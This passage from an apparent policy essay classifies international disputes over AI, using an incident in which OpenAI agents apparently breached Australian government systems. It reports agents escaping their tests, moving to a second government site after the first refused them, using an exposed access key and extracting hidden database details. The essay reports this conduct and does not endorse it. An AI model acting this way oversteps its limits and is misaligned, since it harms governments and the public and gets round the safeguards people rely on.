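By this standard, the US government did little wrong in June. The intrusion seems to have lasted about an hour, and even OpenAI did not document it until August. The damage was also probably too slight to count, since lawyers who accept the duty usually limit it to serious harm. A later intrusion might be harder to excuse, because after the attack on Hugging Face in July the US government knew that OpenAI's agents could escape their tests. Australia could argue that the US should have required better precautions. Fortune (2026) noted in September that no US law obliged OpenAI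 to disclose such incidents. EU law, by contrast, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two.

### What is new about AI disputes?

Private firms hold the decisive capability in AI, and oil companies once had comparable power over whole economies. Yew and colleagues describe the concession agreements that gave these companies exclusive rights to land in the countries where they drilled, which challenged those countries' authority over their own territory. Such disputes fitted badly into international law even then. When Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, Britain took the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's case to the International Court of Justice. The court decided it had no jurisdiction, partly because Iran's contract with the company was not a treaty with Britain.

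Iran could take over its oil wells, but Australia can't nationalize a model on foreign servers. Australia also depends on OpenAI for most of the evidence. The company is using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search some 50 petabytes of records for signs of what its agents did, and few governments could do this even if they had the records. Countries have long dealt with foreign companies that control a vital resource, but it is newer for such a company to also hold nearly all the information about what the resource has done.

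Nuclear energy is the closest precedent for AI as a technology with both civilian and military uses. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to about 4 percent for a power station can also enrich it to 90 percent for a bomb. Governments responded with inspections that account for the material. The Medicare case shows AI's dual use on a small scale, because skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. In October security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and several Australian government sites went offline for urgent repairs. AI differs from nuclear energy in that a developer can copy a model without depleting the original, so inspectors can't count models as they count uranium. They can count chips, so proposals for checking AI tend to start there.

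The stakes in AI disputes are uncertain and can change during talks. This is also true of cyber operations, where victims often learn the extent of an intrusion months later. In September Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's visits to three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also used an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and extracted hidden details from a database on wildfires. A compensation agreement reached in September would have been based on an incomplete list of incidents.

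Governments have dealt with uncertain stakes before. In 1987 they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before scientists had fully explained the hole over Antarctica. The treaty allows a two-thirds majority to tighten existing limits for everyone, and by 1990 the parties had agreed on a complete phase-out. They could do this partly because substitutes were becoming available and scientists were coming to agree. Chesterman thinks AI is a harder case because it is changing fast and there is no comparable consensus.

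In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in which early rules are easy to impose but may miss the real danger, while later rules fit better but are harder to impose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting now causes a loss of 2 whatever happens, and that waiting causes a loss of 10 if the danger proves real and none otherwise. Acting now has the lower expected loss if the chance of danger is above 20 percent. Two governments with identical values would therefore disagree about when to act if one put the chance at 10 percent and the other at 40 percent. In most bargaining over land, the parties don't have to settle a scientific question like this first.

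The last claim is that a system nobody controls could harm everyone. Climate change is a partial precedent, because emissions anywhere warm the whole planet and each country would like the others to cut first. AI may be easier to manage in one respect, because only a few companies can build frontier models, whereas almost every business burns fuel. But one developer's mistake could do sudden damage, while no single power station can seriously damage the climate.

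Pandemics resemble AI more closely, since one outbreak can harm every country and early warning helps them all. Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and must then notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if the outbreak may threaten other countries. OpenAI took 29 days to report a breach it had already documented. But AI differs from viruses and the earlier shared dangers because it can plan around safeguards. The Medicare agent, for example, turned to a second government site after the first refused it, although it was only looking for statistics and did little harm. Unlike a natural virus, a runaway agent also has a developer, whom governments can fine or sue.

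### Three ways to classify AI disputes

Researchers could keep the existing categories and assign several to each dispute, much as the ICOW researchers record each of a territory's stakes separately. This would keep AI disputes comparable with older ones. But four categories allow 15 combinations, more than the 14 AI cases compared earlier, so most combinations would contain few or no cases. Assigning several categories also doesn't help with the Medicare portal, where the two best labels would put a careless company in the same group as a hostile spy agency.

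A second answer is to add a category for shared technological risk. This would group AI incidents with nuclear accidents and laboratory leaks, which are probably the most useful comparisons. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments including the Soviet Union and the United States adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A researcher who files Chernobyl under Cold War security would probably miss its resemblance to the Medicare case, in which a late warning also led to plans for mandatory reporting.

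Deciding what belongs in the category is difficult. A coder who thinks AI might escape human control would classify a dispute over training limits under it, while one who finds this far-fetched would classify the same dispute as a security dispute between the United States and China. The coding would then depend on the coder's own opinion of AI. The category also only partly fits the Medicare portal case. OpenAI and the Australian government agree that agents should stay within their limits, but they still have to work out who pays when an agent exceeds them.

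The third answer is to sort AI disputes by what the parties must negotiate: access (who may use models, chips and data), pace (how fast developers may increase their models' capabilities), verification (how outsiders check what developers do), liability (who is responsible for harm) and forum (who decides). The table applies these categories to the Medicare portal and to US limits on chips for China.

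| To be negotiated | Medicare portal | Chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether companies train models in Australia, and with whose copyrighted work | Which chips China may buy or rent remotely |
| Pace | Barely an issue | Central, because fewer chips mean slower training |
| Verification | Independent tests of models, and deadlines for reporting incidents | Proof of where chips are and who uses them |
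| Liability | Penalties, and the proposed offense of failing to prevent harm | Mostly fines for smugglers |
| Forum | An Australian regulator, Australian courts or a Californian one | Trade talks or separate talks on safety |

This scheme shows that the Medicare dispute is close to settlement on mandatory reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which gives them another reason to agree. Kwon said OpenAI had recently told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, so the company had changed its behavior, at least on reporting, before any law required it.

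Disputes over access are harder to classify. Australian security agencies want frontier companies to train models in the country so that the government can gain "access and influence", and the companies say that this would require changes to copyright law. Australian musicians and publishers object. A researcher who classified the whole dispute as a security issue would have no reason to expect a disagreement over copyright.

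The scheme also suggests why chips are harder to negotiate over than incident reports. Governments can divide access to chips by moving a performance threshold, but any increase in China's pace reduces the United States' lead. Liability was not the main subject of any of the 14 earlier cases. Diplomats have mostly left it to national courts and legislatures, so foreign victims depend on laws they had no part in writing.

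The third scheme doesn't explain well why the parties care so much. The United States sells Australia the same chips it keeps from China. The headings are identical in both relationships, but Washington regards China as a rival and Australia as a friend, a difference the security category captures. The scheme doesn't explain the uproar in Australia either, since the agent took little of value. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls Medicare "a prized and trusted institution" and cites an August survey in which 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. Mansbach and Vasquez would call Medicare a symbolic stake.

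Researchers using these headings would have to take them from the opening demands, as with depth, and separately record who the parties are and how each describes the dispute. This combination seems the most useful of the three answers for AI, although it takes more work and nobody appears to have tried it on a large sample.

Older disputes would be a good place to start, because their outcomes are known. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada had not ordered the pollution and the smelter's owners did not intend the damage, much as with the Medicare portal. Under the usual categories, this might count as a resource dispute, or it might not fit any of them. Under the third scheme, it has a forum, the arbitral tribunal that the two governments set up in 1935. It also involves liability, since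 Canada paid for the damage, and verification, since the tribunal ordered the smelter to install instruments that recorded sulfur dioxide. In its final decision of 1941, the tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions, which is roughly comparable to a speed limit on AI development.
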